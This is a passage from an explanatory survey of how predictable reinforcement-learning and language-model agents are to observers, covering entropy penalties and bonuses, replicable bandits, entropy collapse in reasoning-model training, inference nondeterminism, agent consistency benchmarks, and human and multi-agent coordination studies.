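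SMiRL, the surprise-minimising method described earlier, rewards log p(y), which is exactly the opposite. PARL conflicts less with this kind of curiosity. When the next state is uncertain, the divergence equals the average of −log p(y), minus the entropy of the next state given the action, which is PARL's surrogate. A curious agent of this kind therefore looks for rare states but prefers reliable ways of reaching them. It would have a reason to try the unfamiliar side of the planter, and some reason to avoid wet paving.

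Still and Precup's examples show that seeking information can also produce random behaviour. In one, the agent has two states and can choose how likely it is to switch between them. When reward is ignored, their method gives equal probability to two actions, one that always stays and one that always switches. Switching every time would be equally informative by their measure and perfectly predictable. The method randomises because of how it treats actions with equal scores, as in the planter example.

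In the other example, one state is reliable and the other sends the agent to either state with equal probability. The best policy stays in the reliable state with probability 3/4. An agent with a counter could instead leave on every fourth visit, with the same frequencies of states and actions. Still and Precup had not yet tested their method against others, so their result shows that a deterministic policy can explore in a directed way, but gives little evidence of how well this works in large problems.

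### Randomness that an observer shares

Computers usually produce random numbers from a formula and a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same program and seed gets the same numbers. If the company gives the seed to a trusted observer, she can reproduce the robot's coin tosses, but they remain random to the thief. She may also need the robot's record, because the odds on each trip often depend on earlier payoffs. If the thief gets both the seed and the record, he can predict every trip and rob the robot every time.

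An observer can predict some learners' choices from a shared seed, without seeing their payoffs. Esfandiari and colleagues call a bandit algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs with the same seed, but separate draws of the payoffs, make the same sequence of choices with probability at least 1 − ρ. They describe such algorithms as predictable. An observer with the seed could run her own copy on a street with the same odds and expect the robot to make the same choices. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) applies the definition to learners that must also satisfy constraints.

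The main method is a shared random threshold. If the robot drops a side once the other seems better by a fixed 0.30, two runs that estimate the difference at 0.29 and 0.31 will make different choices. If both runs instead use the shared seed to draw a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4, it falls between their estimates only 10% of the time. The robot also makes these decisions only at the end of long batches of trips, so the runs have few chances to diverge.

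Komiyama and colleagues prove that a learner with low regret needs randomness to choose consistently across runs with different payoff draws. If the right-hand option improves gradually from clearly worse than the left to clearly better, the probability that a deterministic learner mostly chooses it rises smoothly from below a third to above two thirds, so at some point it is exactly one half. At that point, two runs will differ half the time in which option they mostly choose. To an observer who has the seed but not the payoffs, a random learner can therefore be more predictable than any deterministic learner that performs well.

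This predictability raises the bound on regret. With two options and ρ = 0.1, Esfandiari and colleagues' bound is 400 times the usual one, ignoring constants. Komiyama and colleagues replace the multiplier with an added term that grows much more slowly than ordinary regret, which is why they call replicability "asymptotically free". However, the added term may take a very long time to become negligible. With the same settings and a million trips, it is still about 40 times the ordinary term in their bound, ignoring constants.

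*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) criticises this definition for covering only repetitions that use the same seed, and proposes requiring policies to be close rather than identical. The criticism also applies to the pedestrian, since she does not have the seed.

In reinforcement learning, a shared seed usually gives a weaker guarantee. Hopkins, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Generative to Episodic*, present an algorithm that, with high probability, learns the same policy on two runs with the same seed. For short tasks, the number of samples it needs grows with S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, compared with S⁷A⁷ for the best earlier method. They conclude that exploration is "not a significant barrier" to replicability. But they don't require the agent to visit the same states on both runs while it explores, so a shared seed would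 help someone forecast how the agent behaves after training, but not necessarily during it.

### Turning off the noise after training

A company can turn off an agent's random choices once training is over, as Haarnoja and colleagues recommend for SAC. Jarne Ornia and colleagues measured how this changes the rewards and entropy rates of PPO agents. They ran the same ten agents in each task both ways, first sampling actions from the policy and then, as in the results given earlier, always taking its mean action:

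| Task | Reward, sampled | Rate, sampled | Reward, mean action | Rate, mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,466 | 1.19 | 3,145 | 0.74 |
| Ant | 2,459 | 0.80 | 3,014 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,151 | 1.01 | 5,192 | 0.82 |

Turning off the noise raised reward by 23% to 28% and also made the agents more predictable. The gain in predictability was modest, with the network's typical prediction error falling by about 20% in Walker, 13% in Ant and 9% in HalfCheetah. The spread around each average rate is between 0.27 and 0.43, about as large as the changes, although all three tasks changed in the same direction.

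So most of the error comes from the network's failure to learn how the body moves, as with DDPG. PPO does not train an agent to move in a way that is easy to learn, and an irregular gait stays irregular when the noise is off. The network may also predict mean actions less well because it learned partly from sampled ones.

PARL's results support the explanation about gait. With the lightest penalty, k = 0.05, and the noise still on, its rates were 0.36 in Walker and 0.46 in HalfCheetah, both lower than PPO's with the noise off. In Ant its rate was 0.66, higher than PPO's 0.52. In two of the three tasks, then, what the agent had learned to do affected the rate more than whether it acted at random.

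Turning off the robot's exploration noise removes the entropy of its policy from a pedestrian's expected surprise, but the KL divergence between her forecast and the robot's behaviour remains.

### Does an entropy penalty stop an agent from learning?

PARL applies its penalty during training, when the agent still has to explore. Jarne Ornia and colleagues reply that this isn't a problem in theory, because they assume the agent can get from any state to any other (ergodicity) and so will eventually visit all of them. The assumption fails for a robot that always goes left, and even where it holds, the guarantee is weak because it sets no time limit. A robot that goes right once in 10,000 trips will eventually visit the right-hand side, but probably not before the crew has changed the pavement again. An agent can also visit every state without trying every action in each one.

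PARL's surrogate lets the robot explore dry routes at random but penalises noisy places. If the quickest way to a new address crosses wet paving, the robot may stop taking that route before learning how much time it saves.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that, in practice, the agent's model of the world is poor for many steps at the start, so the entropy signal is very noisy, and this favours exploration. That may be true of the first steps, but PARL estimates entropy from the model's prediction errors, which are usually largest where the model has seen the least data. An agent penalised for these errors has a reason to stay with what it knows, whereas many curious agents are rewarded for the same errors. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also train the model on data from a random policy before the agent starts learning, which shortens the noisy period their argument relies on.

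Their code includes a more convincing remedy, a delay during which the agent improves its policy without any entropy penalty, so that it can explore first and become predictable later. The nearly unchanged rewards at k = 0.05 suggest that a light penalty did little harm to learning. It is harder to tell whether the penalty harmed learning at k = 0.5. Walker may have lost 61% of its reward because predictable behaviour earns less, or because the agent never found a gait that was both fast and regular. Jarne Ornia and colleagues concede that avoiding high-entropy policies may restrict an agent's ability to learn the best behaviour.

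Delaying the penalty only works if the agent can stop exploring at some point, and a robot that keeps learning on the street can't. When a crew widens the right-hand side, the robot's network is already accurate, the early noise has gone and the delay is over, so the penalty applies in full just when the robot needs to explore again. Still and Precup argue that it is useful to know more about an environment than current rewards require, because the environment may change. For this robot, the scheduled trips are probably the better answer. Since the pavement can change at any time, the robot would have to keep making them at a steady rate instead of reducing them over time, and each one would take a little time. Someone would also have to tell the pedestrian which trips were for exploration.

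## Entropy and consistency in language-model agents

Suppose the delivery company lets a language model plan the robot's trips. The model writes text that includes commands such as "pass left". It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses the softmax formula to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then usually draws one at random according to these probabilities.

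*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. The model has about 150,000 tokens to choose from, whereas an agent playing an Atari game has about ten actions.

While the model is only writing, its environment adds no noise, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's own choices, and PARL's surrogate would be zero for every policy. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty as token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities averaged over the tokens it writes.

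### Why token entropy collapses

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

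This method doesn't penalise randomness, but entropy falls anyway. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems. Token entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

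They explain the fall with an approximation for a small training step with learning rate η:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, A(a) is its advantage, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when likelier actions tend to be better. Suppose a model uses one method for a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and only one of them works. If the common method works, the covariance is about 0.2 and training lowers entropy. If the rare one works, the covariance is about −0.2 and training raises entropy. A model that already prefers good methods therefore becomes less random as it learns.

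The proof assumes a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, which language models don't have. But when Cui and colleagues tracked one model during training, the covariance stayed positive, rising and falling much as the formula predicts. A small fraction of tokens produced most of the effect. The 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

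*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which a less random model finds fewer new solutions, so training reinforces an even narrower set. Sampling at a higher temperature delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to work that *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews. The training algorithm may also contribute. PPO and GRPO clip large changes in a token's probability, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper limit lowers entropy while the lower limit raises it.

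### Trading entropy for score

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the relation between a model's test score R and its token entropy H:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, a model scores 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 38% when its entropy falls to 0.1, and 40% at zero. The score can't go above b − a, so further training barely improves it once the entropy is gone.

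For the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and used it to forecast scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. They mostly use "predictable" to mean that a researcher can forecast a score in this way. They also call entropy a measure of how predictable an agent's actions are, and in that sense ordinary training makes a language model more predictable even when that isn't a goal. They caution that other studies, with different models or data, found different patterns, so the curve may not be universal.

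To get past the ceiling, they restrain the few tokens with very high covariance. One method, Clip-Cov, picks a small random share of these tokens and leaves them out of the update. The other, KL-Cov, penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The results below are average scores on seven maths tests, along with scores on AIME 2024, a hard competition:

| Training method | 7B model, average | 32B model, average | 32B model, AIME 2024 |
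|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The larger model gained more from KL-Cov, mostly on harder tests. On MATH-500, where GRPO already scored 84.2, KL-Cov added only 0.4 points.

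In four of the seven tests, the models always chose the most likely token, so they could benefit from randomness in training without using any in the test. The same was true of SAC's simulated robots.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several such methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Clip-Cov had the best average score at the smaller size and KL-Cov at the larger, which supports Cui and colleagues' remedies. But the methods' ranking by score did not match their ranking by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Late in training, the 7B Clip-Cov model's score on the same test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. High entropy may therefore accompany good exploration without causing the model to improve.

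### Whether an entropy bonus helps

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues tried SAC's entropy bonus with four weights. At 0.0001 and 0.001 it had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the model did no better than the baselines.

Huang and colleagues found that the effect of the bonuses depends on how long answers can be. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Small bonuses helped when maths answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt when the limit was 4,096 tokens or more. In Countdown with a 512-token limit, the largest bonus cut accuracy from 64.1% to about zero.

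Their explanation is that, at any given point in a text, most of the 150,000 tokens make no sense. An entropy bonus raises each of their probabilities only slightly, but the increases add up. If the chance of a nonsensical token is ε at each step, a text of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − ε)^T. When ε is one in a thousand, this probability is 60% for 512 tokens and under 2% for 4,096. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a model can sometimes recover from a bad token, but it fits the pattern of results.

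A formula in *SAGE* points to the same problem. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. With an entropy bonus of weight α as well, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β))

where π_ref is the original model and r is the reward. Suppose the original model finds a sensible response a million times likelier than a garbled one, and both earn the same reward. With no bonus, the ratio stays at a million. If α equals β, it falls to a thousand.

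Huang and colleagues' method gives the bonus only for spreading probability among plausible tokens, such as the two most likely. They report that it beats ordinary PPO and the standard bonus on maths, Countdown and a test of how well responses match people's preferences. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) also argues that bonuses become fragile as texts get longer, and encourages exploration by lowering a conditional entropy instead.

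Entropy bonuses may sometimes work at this scale, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without them. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts each token's advantage according to its log-probability and shows that one version of this adjustment is exactly equivalent to an entropy bonus but requires less computation.

Other evidence supports reducing entropy instead. According to *Entropy Regularization* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that minimising token entropy on a model's own unlabelled outputs substantially improved its results in maths, physics and coding. A model that already knows a good method may gain more from using it consistently than from trying others. But low entropy can also make a model overconfident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds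 that the more severely entropy collapses, the less well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### One decision in many wordings

Someone watching the delivery robot doesn't care how the model phrases its plans. Suppose two models each write 20 tokens of explanation and then one token that sends the robot left or right. The first model below chooses each explanation token from two equally likely synonyms, while the second always writes the same explanation.

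| Model | Average token entropy (bits) | Entropy of the robot's turn (bits) | Pedestrian's best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied explanation, always "left" | 0.95 | 0 | 100% |
| Fixed explanation, "left" or "right" with equal probability | 0.05 | 1 | 50% |

By token entropy, the second model looks twenty times as predictable, but the pedestrian would much rather meet the first.

The uncertain token can also come early and determine what follows. If the model begins a plan with "First, phone the customer", its next ten actions may differ from those that follow "First, check the map". Real models seem to have such points. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that entropy is higher at tokens where the model plans or changes direction than at tokens where it carries out a step. According to *R^3* (2026), Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that a small set of high-entropy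 "forking tokens" has a disproportionate effect on how varied a model's reasoning is.

If the text alone determines an agent's actions, the entropy of the actions cannot exceed the total entropy of the text. But that total can be large even when the average per token is tiny. An 8,000-token plan with an average of 0.01 bits per token has 80 bits of entropy. Entropy collapse in training is therefore weak evidence that anyone could forecast the resulting agent's actions.

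### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

After training, a developer can make a model less random by lowering its sampling temperature, which works like τ in the softmax policy. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, the first token's probability rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.98 at 0.1. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

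In practice, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it always picks the most likely token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause to how servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in rounding can change which one ranks first.

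An AI company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, the responses split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Someone predicting the whole response would have been right at most 7.8% of the time, but could have predicted the birthplace almost perfectly.

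With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test, this slowed generation from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable even above temperature zero. An observer with the same model, prompt and seed could then reproduce the agent's choices exactly, as with the shared seeds for bandits.

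Small differences matter more the longer an agent runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that rounding differences in a reasoning model's early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. An agent that searches the web or talks to customers also receives different inputs on each run, and no change to the arithmetic can prevent that.

### How often agents repeat themselves

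Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The models ran at temperature 1 with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One set of tasks, GAIA, requires web browsing and reasoning in several steps, and the other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives their corrected scores. The ranges below run from the least to the most consistent model, and 1 means that all runs agree:

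| What the runs have in common | Yagubyan | Rabanser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of action types | not measured | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | 0.71–0.92 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Details given to the tools | 0.57–0.81 | not measured |
| Success or failure | not measured | 0.55–0.87 |
| Exact wording of the final response | 0.01–0.08 | not measured |

Both studies score the order of actions by counting the changes needed to turn one run's sequence into another's. The score therefore roughly measures how accurate an observer would be if she predicted that the next run would repeat the one she had just seen. Agents did worse on this measure in the second study despite the lower temperature, probably because its tasks were longer and more open. Rabanser and colleagues use the phrase "what but not when" to describe their finding that agents chose similar actions on each run but took them in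 different orders.

In Yagubyan's study, 60% of the differences in tool use first appeared in the first two steps, which is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average. The more useful finding is that when a model used its tools in nearly the same order every time, it completed 90% of its runs correctly, compared with 61% when the order varied more. Variation in the details, such as searching for "Alice" or "alice", had no significant relation to success.

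If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, although an observer who always predicted success would be right 80% of the time. An agent can also score well by always failing. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 17% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, among the highest.

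Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability separately and define it differently. They call an agent predictable if its stated confidence shows when it will succeed. After each task they ask the agent how confident it is, and they subtract the average squared error of these confidence ratings from 1. An agent that always said 50% would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 scored below that. Recent models do better, with scores of up to 0.84. But an agent could be right about its chances of success while taking a different route every time, so a good score doesn't mean that an observer can forecast its actions.

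More capable models aren't reliably more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

### Rewarding agreement between runs

A developer can also train an agent to be consistent. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) run an agent twice from the same point and compare its actions at each step. A language-comparison model scores each pair 0 if the two actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence is the expected total of these scores, with later steps counting for less. Different wordings of the same decision don't add to the divergence, which avoids the main problem with token entropy.

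The researchers trained a network to estimate this divergence and used it as a reward for fine-tuning. In seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' scores varied less from run to run, with variation falling by up to half. Their progress on the tasks improved in all eight.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration an agent needs to discover new strategies. These results show no such conflict, but the agents started from models that had already learned a great deal. The conflict might appear on problems that the original model almost never solves, where finding a rare success matters most.

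Agreement between runs is close to the objective that Lepers and colleagues gave their first predictable agents. An observer who guesses by sampling from the agent's true action probabilities is wrong exactly as often as two of its runs disagree, so rewarding agreement makes the agent easier to predict for someone who already knows its policy. This reduces the entropy part of an observer's expected surprise but gives the agent no reason to do what a newcomer would expect, so an agent that always handles refunds in the same unusual order would get a perfect score.

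A closer test would show a person or another model the task and the agent's first few actions, ask them to predict the next one, and reward the agent when the prediction is right. The agent would also need a reward for the task itself, or it might learn to repeat one harmless tool call forever, like the maze agent that kept pushing against a wall. None of these studies trains a language model this way. They also don't compare how consistently agents act after training with high and low entropy, so it is unclear whether the randomness that helped Cui and colleagues' models learn would make an agent's actions harder to predict.

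## Whether people and partner agents predict such agents better

So far, most of the observers predicting these agents have been formulas or neural networks. A robot that scores well on a formal measure of predictability may still be hard for a pedestrian to predict, and predicting it better may not help her much.

### People who make themselves predictable

People seem to make themselves more predictable to help them coordinate, even when no one tells them to. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper and colleagues (2011) sat pairs of participants side by side and had them respond to signals by pressing one of two keys. In two experiments the partners tried to press at the same moment, and in another they tried to press in close succession. Participants varied their timing less than when they did the task alone, and the pairs with the least variable timing coordinated best. The link between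 variability and coordination disappeared when two people did separate tasks next to each other with no intention to coordinate.

Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013), in *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, tested when people coordinate by making their movements less variable. Twenty-four students worked in pairs, each moving a cursor to a target and trying to arrive at the same time as their partner. When a cardboard screen hid their partner, they moved faster and less variably than when they could see each other, and their arrival times were equally close. Steadier timing was associated with better coordination only when the partner was hidden, even after the researchers controlled for speed.

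The researchers then shuffled the trials, pairing each person's movement with one their partner had made in a different trial. The arrival times then matched less well, especially for people who could see each other. These people had apparently been adjusting to each other's movements, whereas people who couldn't see their partner had relied more on keeping their own movements regular. The study had only twelve pairs, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that a pedestrian most needs a robot's movements to be regular when she has to choose a side before she can see it turn.

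People may also become faster and steadier simply because someone else is in the room. Glover and Dixon, in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action*, avoided this problem by changing only the goal. In each of 32 pairs, one person pressed a key at any time after a tone, and the other had to press as soon as possible afterwards. In some rounds the first person tried to help the second react quickly, and in others they tried to hinder them:

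| Measure | Cooperating | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| First person's average delay (ms) | 1,134 | 2,968 |
| Standard deviation of that delay (ms) | 312 | 2,575 |
| Average surprise of the first press (bits) | 7.92 | 10.72 |
| Second person's average reaction time (ms) | 199 | 232 |

The surprise of a press is −log₂ p, where p is the chance that the press comes in a particular millisecond, given that it hasn't come yet. A typical press had a chance of about 1 in 240 per millisecond when the pair cooperated and 1 in 1,700 when they competed. Surprise predicted reaction times better than the average and spread of the delays did. Once the statistical model included surprise, adding whether the pair was cooperating or competing didn't improve the fit.

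This is good evidence that a measure from information theory can track what people can anticipate, at least for timing. But the practical effect was small, since making a press seven times as likely in any given millisecond saved the partner only 33 milliseconds.

In a second experiment, 64 people reacted to a drawing of a finger pressing a button, with timings recorded from the pairs. They took 310 milliseconds with the cooperative timings and 346 with the competitive ones, so regularity can help even when the partner isn't human. But the surprise measure no longer explained the whole difference. Glover and Dixon suspect that people had too few trials to learn the finger's timing and so relied on their prior expectations. A pedestrian meeting a delivery robot for the first time would also have to rely mostly on prior expectations.

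People also use regularity when they work with a machine that makes mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked people to decide when to accept an AI adviser's recommendations and when to override them. Teams did better when the adviser's errors followed a simple rule than when they were partly random. For example, a person who notices that an adviser is wrong on every rainy day and never on a dry one can tell when to override it. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, every recommendation would be equally doubtful, however long she worked with the adviser.

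### Methods that lack a human test

Researchers have tested planning over whole courses of action on people, with mixed results for direct paths and better ones for t-predictability.

The planners that work one step at a time and the learning methods PARL, RPC and SMiRL have had no such test. The evidence for all of them comes from simulations.

It is therefore unknown whether people would predict the maze agent that follows walls, or the PARL car that stops overtaking, better than they would predict an ordinary agent. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by stopping a video just before each choice and asking viewers what the agent will do next, much as Fisac and colleagues did with their robot's targets.

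### Agents rewarded for meeting expectations

Partner agents are easier to study than people because researchers can train them in large numbers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, gave each agent in a team an extra reward for behaving as its neighbours would expect:

r = −(1/|N|) Σⱼ ‖o′ⱼ − f(oⱼ, a)‖

Here N is the set of agents within view, including the agent itself, and a is the agent's action. The term oⱼ is the part of the agent's current observation that neighbour j can also see, and o′ⱼ is the same part one step later. The function f is a learned model that predicts o′ⱼ. An agent can't access its neighbours' models, so it uses its own instead. Against opponents, the formula has no minus sign, so the agent earns more by being surprising.

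The researchers trained teams five times on each task. The "curiosity" column below gives the better of two methods that reward an agent for prediction errors, which is the opposite of what ELIGN does with teammates:

| Task | No extra reward | Curiosity | Matching its own forecast | Matching teammates' forecasts | Surprising opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three goals | 139 | 134 | 156 | 141 | – |
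| Four agents of two sizes and speeds cover four goals | 284 | 286 | 292 | 312 | – |
| Reach a goal without revealing which one it is | 94 | 85 | 70 | 102 | 92 |
| Escape from pursuers | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.6 | −7.7 | −2.5 |
| Keep opponents away from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 19.5 |

The best ELIGN version beat both alternatives in every row, and being surprising helped most in the last two tasks, as game theory would suggest. But most of the gains are uncertain. In the two cooperative tasks, the best ELIGN score is less than two standard errors above the score without an extra reward. The gain in the last task is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors. When the mixed team grew from four agents to six, curiosity outscored ELIGN by 703 to 647.

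ELIGN also helped agents divide up work. When three agents started equally far from every goal, those without the extra reward moved towards the same goal, while those with it spread out. On average, ELIGN agents did better with partners from other training runs than agents without the extra reward did.

But the formula doesn't account for how hard an agent's action is to guess, because the model f receives the action before it makes its forecast. A real neighbour doesn't have that information. If a robot tosses a coin to choose which side of the planter to pass, f can forecast the result perfectly either way, so the robot isn't penalised for choosing at random. PARL's surrogate also leaves out this kind of randomness. This is probably why ELIGN can work alongside the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Ma and colleagues mostly used. Their scores are evidence of better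 teamwork, but they don't establish that teammates became better at forecasting each other's choices.

Ma and colleagues suspect that ELIGN outperformed curiosity partly because their tasks needed little exploration. They suggest that in a search and rescue mission, curiosity would help a team find an injured person, and predictability would help several agents carry that person out. They leave open how an agent should decide when to switch between the two.

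### Better partners through random training

Randomness in training can help agents work with unfamiliar partners, as in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and rely on a limited number of hints from each other to play the cards in the right order. Agents that train together can develop private conventions. One team might signal "play your newest card" with a hint about red cards, and another with a hint about blue cards.

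Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, trained teams with PPO and different weights α on the entropy bonus. After training, each agent took only its most likely action. The researchers then compared how well agents played with the partners they had trained with and with agents from other runs:

| Players | α = 0.01, own partners | α = 0.01, new partners | Higher α, own partners | Higher α, new partners |
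|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The higher α is 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. With four players, the larger bonus lowered agents' scores with their own partners by a quarter of a point and raised their scores with new partners by almost 24 points.

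A smaller game from the same paper helps explain this. Two players choose simultaneously from three options. If both choose option 1 or both choose option 2, they earn 2. If one chooses option 1 and the other option 2, they lose 2. If either player chooses option 3, they earn 1 whatever the other does.

Agents that train with little randomness settle on option 1 or option 2. They earn 2 with their own partners but 0 on average with agents from other runs, which are equally likely to have settled on either option. With α = 1.2, the exact solution gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Against a partner this random, options 1 and 2 each earn 0.44 on average, because the matches and clashes cancel out, while option 3 always earns 1. Once the randomness is turned off, every agent therefore chooses option 3 and earns 1 with any partner. At the planter, the equivalent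 of option 3 might be for the robot to stop and let the pedestrian choose a side.

This result suggests that entropy during training can make an agent more predictable to new partners afterwards. The finished Hanabi agents are almost all deterministic, whichever α they trained with, so their action entropy is close to zero. But an agent trained with a low α follows conventions that a new partner doesn't know. In terms of the pedestrian's expected surprise, more randomness in training seems to reduce the KL divergence, which is the part caused by a wrong forecast. A company might therefore train its robots with more randomness so that strangers can work with them later. The scores are only indirect evidence for the smaller divergence, since Forkel and colleagues measured how well agents played together, not how accurately they forecast each other.

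They also prove that, for a simple kind of policy, a large enough bonus always leads training to the same result. The proof covers a bonus for the randomness of the current action, like the one in PPO, but not the full maximum-entropy objective, which also counts future randomness. With that objective, a larger bonus can make an arbitrary convention more attractive if the convention leads to a state with many available actions.

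High entropy can also prevent agents from learning to cooperate at all. In another small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and giving up earns 1. If Alice can show Bob the pet at a loss of 8 points, the two can still earn 2, which is better than giving up. But when α is high enough to remove arbitrary signals, Bob guesses too randomly for showing him the pet to be worthwhile, and Alice learns to give up. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents became compatible with new partners only when α was so high that they couldn't learn effectively.

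Risk aversion, like randomness, can help agents play with new partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a smaller version of Hanabi and an entropy weight of only 0.001. Standard agents' scores again dropped sharply with new partners, but the scores of agents trained to be risk-averse dropped less.

### Forecasting an agent in new conditions

Even a long record of an agent's behaviour may not help an observer once conditions change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what an observer could conclude from perfect data on an agent's actions and their results. They assume that the agent always takes the action it believes is best, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

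In one of their examples, an AI chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. Blood pressure affects how well they work. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is in a certain state, A always works and B works half the time. A second drug then puts every patient's blood pressure into that state. The observer might expect the AI to choose A, but she has never seen how the other 60% of patients respond in that state, and the AI could believe either of the following:

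| What the AI believes about the other 60% | Expected success of A | Expected success of B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would always work and B never | 100% | 20% | A |
| B would always work and A never | 40% | 80% | B |

Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so she can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. With these success rates, their theorem would let her rule out B only if more than two thirds of patients had been in that state from the start.

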